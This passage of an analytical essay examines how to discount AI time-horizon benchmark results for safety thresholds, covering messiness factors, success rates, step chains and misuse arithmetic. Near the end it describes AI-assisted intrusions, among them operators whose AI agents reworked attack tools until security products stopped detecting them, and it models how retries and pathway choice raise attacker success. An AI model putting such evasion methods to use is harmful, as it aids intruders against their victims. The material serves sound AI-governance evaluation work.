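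Naam's 8.8 hours is also an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Under the rule of five points per doubling, going from four hours to 8.8 takes just under six points on Epoch's index. Those points may well reflect a real difference in ability, but no one has shown that the rule still holds beyond the range METR's tasks cover.

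The table applies the corrections in turn to the OpenAI comparison:

| Benchmark horizon divided by real horizon | At 80% success | At 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Naam's estimate, with the 50% column worked out as above | 33 | 20 |
| After adding 60 to 90 minutes for an outsider | 5 to 7 | 12 to 14 |
| Also using Claude Mythos Preview's four hours at 80% | 2 to 3 | 5 to 6 |

All of these numbers are uncertain. The correction for outsiders comes from four small jobs at METR, and it should not apply if OpenAI's estimates already describe an outsider. The last row relies on Claude Mythos Preview, an older model from a different company, so it understates the gap if OpenAI's October agents are better.

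Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks has the same effect. Impossible tasks and broken tools should be removed from the data, because they reveal little about the model. But ambiguity is part of what makes real work messy, so adjusting for it removes some of the effect that a messiness discount is supposed to capture.

Even so, 33 is a poor choice for a discount, because much of it probably comes from comparing experts' hours with outsiders' hours and from using a benchmark figure that nobody measured. METR's code review gives some independent support for a discount of about three, since a fall in success from 56% to 31% on METR's curve corresponds to a horizon about one third as long. The review covered small, well-described fixes (the human versions averaged about 17 lines), so three may be too low for open-ended research.

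### Separating a change of field from messiness

A change of field can produce a gap as large as Naam's even when the tasks are no messier. For example, METR found a 40- to 100-fold drop from software to visual computer use, though some of the benchmarks behind such figures are as tidy as coding tests, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

An evaluator can separate the effect of messiness from the effect of working through a screen by also testing the model on tidy screen tasks. Suppose a model's real horizon for processing insurance claims through an office program is 120 times shorter than its software horizon, and its horizon on tidy screen tasks is 40 times shorter. Messiness can then account for at most the remaining factor of three. If the tidy screen horizon were 100 times shorter, messiness could account for a factor of at most 1.2. Treating the whole factor of 120 as a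 messiness discount would be a mistake. The error would become serious once a new model learned to read screens well, because most of the gap would disappear but the rule would still apply the full discount.

The comparison with OpenAI and Google lacks the middle step. Their staff asked agents to watch training runs and explain results as well as write code, while METR's suite consists mainly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Some of Naam's gap may come from this difference. METR's code reviews avoid the problem because both scores are for the same change to the same project. That makes them better evidence on messiness, though they cover much less of it.

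### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's larger claim is that the gap between benchmarks and real work widens every month. As evidence, he says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, but that is reassuring only if real horizons grow at least as fast as benchmark horizons.

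OpenAI's November figures support him at 80% success, but only weakly at 50%. Fitting a curve to the two bands in each month gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 min | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

A benchmark horizon that doubles every four months grows 3.4 times in the same seven months. Compared with that growth, the gap widened about 2.6-fold at 80% success but only 1.3-fold at 50%. The 50% horizon on real work grew at a rate equivalent to doubling every five months, close to the benchmark's pace. The 80% horizon moved from 16 to 28 minutes when a single rate changed by three points, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Staff may also have given harder work to the better models, which would reduce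 the measured growth at both levels.

METR's code review is a second, independent source of evidence on the trend. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. METR rightly treats this as weak evidence. When it included only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the automated score, although that result is also noisy.

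The gap in points would also widen if maintainers always rejected the same share of the changes that pass the tests. If they reject 45%, a model that passes 40% of the tests has a gap of 18 points, and one that passes 70% has a gap of about 32. The models in METR's study went from passing about 32% of the tests to about 66% in roughly 15 months. At a constant 45% rejection rate, that improvement would have widened the gap by 12 or 13 points a year, slightly more than METR observed. So the share of test-passing changes that maintainers would reject does not seem to have grown, and it may have shrunk.

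The reasons for rejection partly fit that interpretation. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. The earlier change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more mixed. Acceptance rose a lot, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without properly solving the problem.

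Kwa and colleagues provide the main evidence that the gap between test scores and real work is constant. Success rose by similar amounts on the messier and tidier halves of their tasks, though none of the tasks was very messy. However, faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over to real work. One possible reason, which METR gave in August 2025, is that developers increasingly train models on work that a program can mark. That training could improve test scores without improving the parts of a job that no program checks. METR added that if AI models became good at judging messier work, developers could train on their judgements instead, and the gap might be easier to close.

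A roughly constant gap fits the evidence on ordinary software about as well as a growing one. For research tasks, Naam may be right that the gap is growing, but seven months of data with a changing mix of tasks isn't enough to tell. A stronger test would run each new model on a fixed set of old research tasks and have the researchers who first assigned the work judge the results.

The trend in the gap changes the timing more when the threshold is further away. Suppose a model has just reached a threshold on a benchmark, but its horizon on real work is one fifth as long. If benchmark horizons double every four months and the gap stays constant, later models reach the threshold on real work in about nine months. If the gap doubles every year, real horizons double only every six months, and it takes about 14 months. If the gap halves every year, it takes about seven. For a threshold ten doublings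 of the real horizon away, it takes about 3.3 years with a constant gap, 5 years if the gap doubles every year and 2.5 years if it halves.

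## Discounting a measured time horizon

METR's code review suggests that tests overstate a model's horizon on small software fixes by a factor of about three. Naam puts the factor for AI research at 33. The four main ways of applying such a discount to a new model's result can put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold.

Suppose a regulator is worried about one pathway step that takes a skilled person four hours, and requires stronger safeguards once a model's 50% horizon reaches four hours. Without a discount, the earlier model with a 16-hour horizon is well past the threshold, and the fitted curve gives it about a 77% chance of completing a four-hour task.

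### Dividing by a constant

The simplest method divides the horizon by a fixed number, k:

discounted horizon = h / k

Dividing h by k divides the odds of success by k^β at every task length. With k = 10 and β = 0.86, the odds on the four-hour task fall from about 3.3 to 0.45, which lowers the chance of success from 77% to 31%. The discounted horizon is 1.6 hours, below the threshold. With k = 3, the chance of success is 56% and the horizon is 5.3 hours, still above the threshold.

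This method assumes that the same factor applies to short and long tasks. METR's contractors seemed to lose a roughly fixed amount of time per job to missing context, which casts doubt on that assumption. The same factor can also represent different changes in difficulty, depending on task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

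Dividing 16 hours by 33 gives 29 minutes, at the top of the flat range. Dividing by 100 gives just under ten minutes, which implies almost the same ability despite the much larger discount. Naam's real-work horizons of nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI are also in that range. If the companies' own tasks behave like METR's, the difference between those two horizons is weak evidence of which agents are better.

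Dividing the measured horizon also implies that the model would succeed on a short enough version of the work, which isn't always true. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, a result that a shorter assignment might not have changed.

### Requiring a higher success rate

A regulator can instead leave the curve alone and ask for more than 50% success. METR (2026), in a March analysis of its own modelling choices, gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

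p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For the 16-hour model it gives:

| Success rate required | Horizon | Same as dividing by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 1 |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 5 |
| 90% | 75 minutes | 13 |
| 95% | 31 minutes | 31 |
| 99% | 4.6 minutes | 207 |

The model's estimated chance of succeeding at the four-hour task is still 77%, but the regulator now requires 80% to count it as capable, so it falls short.

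In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues for a stricter standard because reliability has been the main weakness of generative AI, and a graph of 50% success doesn't address it. He is right that many jobs need a higher success rate than that. Thomas Kwa, in METR's notes on time horizons, says that some work is worth automating only at 98% success or more, because mistakes do serious damage or are hard to spot.

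People often fail at long tasks too. The professionals METR hired succeeded in only about half of their attempts on its two harder task collections, though Kwa says they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that using the same success rate for tasks of every length probably understates how fast AI is catching up with people. A rule that requires 95% success on a week of work may set a standard that a competent human criminal couldn't meet.

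The higher horizons also depend heavily on the shape of the curve, which a few odd results can distort. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. When a model fails some of them, the fitted slope becomes shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. With this strictly better record, the model looked less dangerous at 50%, where its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

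METR also tried fitting one common slope to all models, and this version best predicted results on unseen tasks. With a common slope, requiring 80% success instead of 50% divides every model's horizon by the same constant, so it can't show whether one model is more reliable than another.

Existing task suites are too small to measure a 99% time horizon reliably. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 varied tasks in each band of lengths, which fits a simple calculation. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score on 300 tasks only just supports a claim of 99%. The suite that METR released in January 2026 has only 228 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. The tasks must also be nearly free of faults. If 2% of the tasks in a suite are broken, no model can score above 98%, and every model's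 estimated 99% horizon is zero. If the tasks are too alike, they may leave out whatever would make the model fail in real use.

### Adding messiness to the curve

Dividing treats all real work as equally far from the test. An evaluator who has scored a real task for messiness can put the score into the logistic curve:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t) − γ(m − 3.2))

Here m is the number of METR's messiness factors in the real task, 3.2 is the average for the test tasks, and γ is the penalty for each extra factor. A task of average messiness gets no penalty. Kwa and colleagues found that success dropped by about eight percentage points per factor, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.32 near 50% success.

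Each extra factor then has the same effect as making the task about 45% longer. If the regulator's four-hour step scores 6.2, three factors more than average, the chance of success falls to 56%, the same as if the horizon were divided by three. If the step scores 8, the highest messiness score in METR's data, the chance falls to 42%, the same as if the horizon were divided by six. A tenfold discount would need a score above 9, which no task had.

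That is a useful check on large discounts. Someone who divides a measured time horizon by 10 or 33 because of messiness assumes either that the real work is messier than anything METR scored, or that each messiness factor lowers performance more than METR found.

The method has the same weaknesses as the messiness score, such as equal weights for every factor and a penalty estimated from older models. The evaluator also has to fit h, β and γ together, because longer tasks in METR's suite tend to be messier and the ordinary slope therefore already includes some of the effect of messiness. Adding a penalty to the old curve without refitting it would count that part twice. METR listed modeling difficulty for AI separately from human time as a reasonable change, but had not yet made it.

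### Multiplying along a chain of steps

A pathway usually has several steps, and the AI system may need to complete all of them. If success on one step doesn't affect success on another, the chance of completing the chain is the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the success rates of four four-hour steps, at 77% each, gives 35%, while the curve gives 50% for a single 16-hour task. For ten such steps, the product is 7%, while the curve gives 31% for a single 40-hour task.

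Part of the difference comes only from how the evaluator chooses to divide the work. The four-hour task has a 77% calculated chance of success as one piece, 70% as four one-hour pieces and 64% as sixteen 15-minute pieces. An agent working on a four-hour test task can go back and fix an early mistake, and METR's results include those recoveries, but multiplying the chances for separate pieces treats every failed piece as final.

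Treating the four steps as independent is an even bigger assumption. GPT-5's success on tasks of similar length depended largely on which task it got. If the four steps call for similar skills, a model that can do one can probably do the others. With no assumption about how the steps are related, the chance of completing all four could be anywhere from 7% to 77%. Repeated attempts and human help can raise that chance further.

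Multiplying works best for steps that fail for unrelated reasons and allow only one try. It is also the only one of the four methods that shows which step limits the pathway.

### Counting the same difficulty twice

The results for the four-hour step are:

| Method | Horizon | Chance on the step | Past the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 16 hours | 77% | Yes |
| Divide by 3 | 5.3 hours | 56% | Yes |
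| Divide by 10 | 1.6 hours | 31% | No |
| Divide by 33 | 29 minutes | 14% | No |
| Require 80% success | 3.2 hours | 77% | No |
| Three extra messiness factors | 5.3 hours | 56% | Yes |
| Treat as four one-hour steps | not applicable | 70% | Yes |

Each of these discounts is defensible, but combining them often penalises the model twice for the same failures. For example, requiring 80% success and then dividing the time horizon by ten gives 19 minutes, a fiftyfold reduction in total.

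Suppose half of the four-hour tasks in a suite are tidy and half are messy, and the model passes 95% of the tidy ones and 59% of the messy ones. Its average is 77%, so it misses an 80% standard because of the messy tasks. If the evaluator then divides the horizon by three for messiness, the evaluator counts those failures twice. An evaluator who thinks the dangerous step resembles the messy half should use 59% without a further discount for messiness.

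A dispute over METR's 80% horizons concerned how to account for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the data with a model that allows for these differences. The post estimated one horizon for tasks of average difficulty for their length and another for tasks picked at random from all those of a given length. At 80% success, the second horizon was about ten times shorter, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. The post concluded that METR's published 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

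Kwa and a statistician who works with METR disagreed with the post. METR fits its curve to all the tasks near a given length, easy or hard, so the spread in difficulty has already flattened the curve. The post's author conceded that METR's method did not describe a task of average difficulty, but doubted that it described a randomly chosen task either. The statistician's own model, which also averaged over the spread, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that the post had mistaken errors in estimated human times for real differences in difficulty.

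METR's side has the stronger argument. Its 80% horizon already includes a penalty for the hard and messy tasks in its suite, and probably one for badly timed tasks. Any further discount should cover only work messier than the suite, which the horizon doesn't account for.

An evaluator can avoid most double counting by first choosing a success rate, based on how reliable the AI would have to be, and then using a gap measured at that rate. Naam's 33-fold gap compares 80% horizons. Dividing the model's 80% horizon of 3.2 hours by 33 gives about six minutes. At 50%, the gap is about 20-fold, which reduces the model's 16-hour horizon to 48 minutes. Dividing the 16 hours by 33 would mix a 50% horizon with an 80% gap.

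### Converting a discount into months

Horizons have grown exponentially, so a discount also says how long it will take later models to make up the difference:

delay = doubling time × log₂ k

METR has published several doubling times, depending on the task suite and the starting year. On its original suite, the doubling time for models released since 2024 was 109 days, or 3.6 months. At that rate, a tenfold discount equals about 12 months of growth and a 33-fold discount about 18.

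| Doubling time | Divide by 3 | Divide by 10 | Divide by 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (expanded suite, since 2024) | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 109 days (original suite, since 2024) | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 131 days (expanded suite, since 2023) | 7 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 196 days (since 2019) | 10 months | 21 months | 32 months |

The table holds only if horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on tests. If they don't, the formula needs the doubling time for real work. Suppose the test horizon has just reached the threshold, the real horizon is a tenth as long, and real horizons double every seven months while test horizons double every 3.6. The real horizon then reaches the threshold after 23 months, by which time the gap has grown from tenfold to nearly 90-fold. Still dividing the test horizon by ten would put the crossing at 12 months, which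 is 11 months too early. If real horizons instead doubled every 2.5 months, the real horizon would reach the threshold in about eight months, and the same calculation would put the crossing nearly four months too late.

That choice makes a large difference in OpenAI's figures. The 50% horizon fitted to its research tasks doubled about every five months, which would close a tenfold gap in 17 months. At 80% success, the fitted growth was so slow that closing the gap would take about five years, although a three-point change in one success rate would cut that to less than two years. There is some reason to expect slower growth on messy work. Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

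The assumption of a constant doubling time may also be wrong. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fit METR's recent results about equally well. If growth is steady, the paper's roughly tenfold cut in the 80% horizon delays the projected date of a one-month horizon by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. If growth is accelerating, the same cut delays it by only 11 months.

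### The case for a discount and the case against

A threshold should track what a model can do. If tests overstate that, a rule based on raw scores will impose safeguards too early. Leaving the scores undiscounted is also a choice of k, since it sets k to one. That value is wrong for software, judging by how many changes the maintainers rejected even though they passed the tests. A discount of somewhat the wrong size may be better than ignoring the gap between tests and real work.

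The objection is that the measured gaps come from ordinary software work, where people want maintainable code or a sound research result, and may not apply to someone who wants to do damage. No comparable study has measured the gap for a network intrusion or a laboratory procedure, so a factor of three applied there would come from a different field. Published estimates also range from about three to more than 30. In the example, only a divisor above four clears the model, so a developer that sees the test score first can pick a divisor that lets it release the model.

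Fixing the divisor before the test removes that temptation but doesn't make an estimate from software work relevant to biology. The case for discounting is therefore strongest for thresholds on AI research, where the work that leads to the hazard is similar to the work in the studies. For other hazards, the undiscounted result should stand until someone measures the gap between test and real-work performance in that field. A regulator can still publish a discounted estimate beside it, as long as the regulator doesn't use that estimate to decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

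### When the measurement cannot support a discount

METR says that its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which for the model in the example means 8 to 32 hours. The threefold discount is also uncertain. The maintainers' review estimated the gap at roughly 18 to 30 percentage points, which translates into a divisor between about 2.3 and 4.5. If the two errors are independent, the discounted horizon is somewhere between 2.5 and 11 hours. The four-hour threshold is inside that range, so the calculation doesn't show whether the model is above or below it.

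METR's original interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range wider than a tenfold discount. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He added that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a suite that happens to be easy raises the estimates for all of them. A rule could therefore compare a new model with an older one that people have already studied in real use.

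These intervals leave out uncertainty in the human task times used to calculate the horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. In the expanded suite, people had completed timed attempts at only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. The longest ratings are more likely to be overestimates, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. METR's rough correction would cut those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60%.

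*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take people through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A consistent timing error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

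For the 16-hour model, METR's correction gives about 11 hours, and the correction for failed attempts gives 20 to 24 hours. The two address different errors, so a fair analysis would need both, and they would partly cancel out. The reanalysis is a blog post whose author used AI to write nearly all the code and could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. That bias could also change the doubling time. For now, the reanalysis supports using horizons to judge how fast models improve, but it gives reason to distrust a rule whose outcome depends on a factor of two in the horizon.

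Discounting a time horizon can't show that a model is below a threshold when the test suite gives only a lower bound on that horizon. No task in METR's January 2026 suite takes more than 30 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November, but a strong enough model can exhaust any suite, and the evaluator then learns only that its horizon is at least, say, 16 hours. Dividing by ten gives at least 1.6 hours, so the discounted horizon could still be above a four-hour threshold. If the discounted lower bound were itself above four hours, it would show that the model is past the threshold.

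Marcus replies that a suite with tasks too easy to measure a model's 50% horizon still has plenty of room to measure its 80% or 95% horizon. That helps at 80%, because the 80% horizon falls among tasks that METR has run. But METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double its estimates of recent models' 80% horizons. A few tasks can also change an estimate substantially. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to seven, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research problems. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

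A discount becomes outdated when either the models or the test changes. METR's expanded suite raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 138 minutes to 214, although the model was the same. If the real horizon was 46 minutes, a third of the old figure, the correct divisor for the new figure would be about 4.7. Dividing the new figure by three would give 71 minutes instead of 46.

### What a discount should state

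A reader can judge a discount only if it comes with the evidence behind it and the limits of its use. For the threefold discount from METR's code review, a usable statement would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | METR's March 2026 review, in which four maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes |
| Field | Small, well-described fixes to three open-source software projects, with one attempt each |
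| Model generation | Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
| Size and interval | Divide the 50% horizon by about 3, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 |
| Expiry date | A fixed date, or earlier if the test suite changes or a new generation of models appears |

A discount should expire sooner when models are closer to the threshold. With a tenfold discount, the 16-hour model's horizon becomes 1.6 hours, only 1.3 doublings below the four-hour threshold. At 3.6 months per doubling, its successors would reach the threshold in less than five months, so a discount valid for a year would be too old to rely on by the time of the decision. METR's factor of three is already too old by this standard, because the newest models in the review came out in 2025 and no one has repeated the review with the models that developers are now assessing.

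## Deciding whether a discount holds when people use the AI to do harm

The discounts worked out so far estimate how well an AI agent does when it works alone on a task that somebody else chose. Most misuse isn't like that. A criminal or a spy can do part of the work personally, pick the target and try again after a failure. This gives four reasons not to discount test scores for a misuse threshold:

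1. A person can take over the messy steps of a pathway and supply context that the model lacks.
2. An attacker can choose a pathway made up mostly of steps that the model does well.
3. Where failure is cheap and success is easy to recognise, an attacker can repeat a step until it works.
4. Many people may try, and for some harms one success is enough.

Any one of these four could make a discount unsafe, but none holds for every attacker or every kind of harm. A regulator who accepts all four without checking will raise false alarms.

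### A five-step pathway in numbers

Suppose a pathway has five steps, each of which would take a skilled person four hours. The model from the earlier examples, with its 16-hour horizon, has a 77% chance of completing each step, or 31% after a tenfold discount to its horizon. An agent that has to complete all five steps alone would succeed about 0.3% of the time (0.31⁵), assuming success on one step doesn't affect the others. A developer could reasonably conclude that the model is far from dangerous.

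Now suppose that only two of the steps are messy, and that a person succeeds at each of them 90% of the time. The model does the other three, which are as clean as test tasks, so its undiscounted success rate of 77% applies to each. Together, the person and the model complete all five steps about 37% of the time.

| Who does the work | Calculation | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all five steps discounted | 0.31⁵ | 0.3% |
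| AI alone, only the two messy steps discounted | 0.77³ × 0.31² | 4.4% |
| Person on the messy steps, AI discounted on the clean ones | 0.9² × 0.31³ | 2.4% |
| Person on the messy steps, AI undiscounted on the clean ones | 0.9² × 0.77³ | 37% |

The chance rises about 130-fold from the top row to the bottom. The person's help accounts for a factor of about eight. The larger factor, about 15, comes from removing the messiness discount from the three clean steps, where it should not have been applied. An evaluator can make that correction without knowing anything about the attacker.

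Uplift also depends on how often the person would finish without the AI, so the 37% alone doesn't measure it. Someone who could manage each clean step 30% of the time would finish about 2% of the time alone, so the AI adds about 35 percentage points. If they could manage each clean step 75% of the time, they would finish 34% of the time alone, and the AI would add only three points.

### Whether a person can do the messy steps

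The example depends heavily on the person's 90% success rate. If the person succeeded at each messy step only 20% of the time, the pair would finish 1.8% of the time, while the AI attempting everything alone would finish 4.4% of the time. A human partner helps only if that person succeeds more often than the model at the steps they take over, which in this example means more than 31% of the time.

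The discount may not hold when novices use the AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology questions and computer-based tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use several leading models from 2025 and the rest had only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little over threefold. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On three of the four benchmarks with results from experts without AI, the assisted novices beat the experts, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

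That is a large uplift, but a person who is right 17% of the time would struggle to get through several steps in a row. The novices were also overconfident, averaging about 45% when they reported complete confidence. On a molecular biology test they scored 25%, compared with 49% for models working alone, so they often failed to get all they could from the AI. Safeguards don't seem to have been the reason, since nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

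All of those tasks were done on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in a physical laboratory, found that participants who used the AI more did not perform better, and suggests that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Training reduces that problem but does not eliminate it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when they were given incorrect mammogram readings that supposedly came from an AI. Accuracy fell less among the more experienced radiologists.

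On clean steps, a person can even make the model less effective. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 participants in a 24-hour hacking contest with 17 new puzzles. The contestants could consult an AI assistant, but vague prompts and missing details often held them back. The best autonomous agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place, at a cost of about $96. Contest puzzles have a clear right answer and no defender, so this result applies to clean steps, where an attacker would do best to let the agent work alone. People could manage some puzzles that were hard for agents because they required a lot of interaction with a live system, and a mixed team can exploit that kind of difference.

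Studies of ordinary work have found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person would outperform about 70% of unassisted people. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

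People working with AI did better than people alone. This gain is uplift, and it supports concern about misuse. But they did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone, so adding a person may not improve on the AI's own score. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, as in the five-step example, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only an association. The studies also differed widely, and AI agents searched for them and extracted the data, with small checks by people.

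The same team's earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), mostly covered older kinds of AI. It found that people and AI together did better than the stronger of the two when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* puts the gain at 0.46 standard deviations and the loss at 0.54. The gain therefore applies to a capable attacker who takes only the steps that the model does badly, but not to a novice who is weaker than the model at everything.

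A partner can also help without much expertise, by clearing small obstacles. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that evaluators should step in when an agent hits a problem unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, because otherwise the test understates what the agent can do at its best. Their own agent published an app in Apple's store with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. An attacker would presumably give that sort of help too, so a test that forbids it leaves out an easy way to raise the model's success rate. Kapoor and colleagues add that one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

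### Choosing an easier pathway

A discount based on the average messiness of a kind of work assumes that attackers take an average route. Amazon's security researchers found an exception in early 2026. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, a Russian-speaking, financially motivated attacker used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon considered the attacker unsophisticated. The campaign succeeded through basic gaps such as weak passwords, and Amazon saw no sign that it relied on flaws in the firewalls' software.

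The attacker also "simply moved on to softer targets rather than persisting" when they met stronger defences, according to Amazon's account, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries*. A test against a well-defended network might have correctly shown that the AI couldn't get this person in, but it would still have been a poor guide to the damage, because the attacker didn't need to enter any particular network.

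Attackers who want a particular target may still have a choice of routes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operators, probably working for Russian intelligence, who wanted information from people connected with Ukraine. They attacked government organisations directly, and they also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and reached guests that way. An evaluator who had scored only the direct route would have overestimated how hard it was to get the information.

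The main reply is that the easiest pathway may not lead to the harm the threshold is meant to prevent. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of completing an easy pathway and a 4% chance of completing a hard one that would do 100 times as much damage. The hard pathway still accounts for ten times as much expected damage. If the threshold exists to prevent the hard pathway, success on the easy one is weak evidence that the model has crossed it. Amazon's attacker stole password databases from several victims and may have been preparing to demand ransoms, which is serious but much less harmful than disabling a power grid.

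Choosing the cleanest pathway also doesn't let an attacker avoid a step that all pathways share, such as a difficult physical procedure required to make a certain weapon. An evaluator who relies on a shared messy step to justify a discount should list the pathways considered, so that specialists can look for one without that step.

### Repeating failed attempts

Even a heavily discounted success rate can be enough for someone who can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

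P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 31% chance of success, ten independent attempts will succeed at least once about 98% of the time. A discount that looked decisive for one attempt therefore has almost no effect when someone can try ten times.

Attempts at the same task with the same model are rarely independent, though. A tenth attempt at a task that the model always fails, as GPT-5 did with some, is no better than the first. One simple way to allow for this is to let q be the share of targets on which the model can succeed at all. If its average success rate is still p, then it succeeds p/q of the time on those targets, and the formula becomes:

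P = q × (1 − (1 − p/q)ⁿ)

| Share of targets on which the model can succeed | One attempt | Ten attempts on the same target |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 98% |
| 80% | 31% | 79% |
| 50% | 31% | 50% |
| 31% | 31% | 31% |

All four rows describe models with the same benchmark score. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to run each task several times and publish the results for each task. Switching targets restores much of the benefit of retrying, even in the bottom row. If the model can enter 31% of networks, and the attacker tries ten unrelated networks once each, the chance of entering at least one is again 98%.

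It also matters whether the attacker can tell which step went wrong. If each attempt at a step has an independent 31% chance of success, an attacker who can check each step of the five-step pathway and try it up to ten times has about an 88% chance of finishing. An attacker who learns only at the end that something failed, and runs the whole pathway ten times, has about a 3% chance. Much of the protection in slow laboratory work comes from not knowing which step failed.

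Some failures prevent further attempts. Suppose each failure in a defended network carries a 20% risk that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. The chance of success within ten attempts then falls from 98% to 69%. It falls to 47% if the risk is 50%, and to 31%, the same as for a single attempt, if every failure shuts the attacker out.

Attackers can sometimes arrange to fail where nobody is watching. The operators who broke into the hotel Wi-Fi companies had AI agents check whether security products detected their tools. When a product did, the agents changed the tools and retested them until the product no longer detected them. A failed version set the attackers back very little, and the result of each check was clear. The attackers had turned part of evading detection into something close to an automatically graded test, even though evasion involves an opponent and so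 looks like one of the messier parts of an intrusion.

### Many attackers

Even if each attacker is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one does can be high. With 200 independent attackers who each have the 0.3% chance from the example, at least one succeeds about 44% of the time. With 20 attackers, the chance is about 6%.

Attackers who use the same model share its weaknesses. If the model can't do a necessary step and none of the attackers can either, all 200 will fail. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one success but not the average number of successes, which remains 200 times about 0.3%, or a little under 0.6. The average is the right measure for frauds and ordinary break-ins, whose damage adds up. The chance of at least one success matters more for a harm too large to tolerate even once.

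The number of people who would try to do harm is probably the least certain figure in this argument. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That count makes it reasonable to assume many attackers for computer crime, though it includes low-risk users and one person may hold several accounts. It doesn't measure how many people would try to make a biological weapon, so a rule for biology shouldn't use it.

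### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

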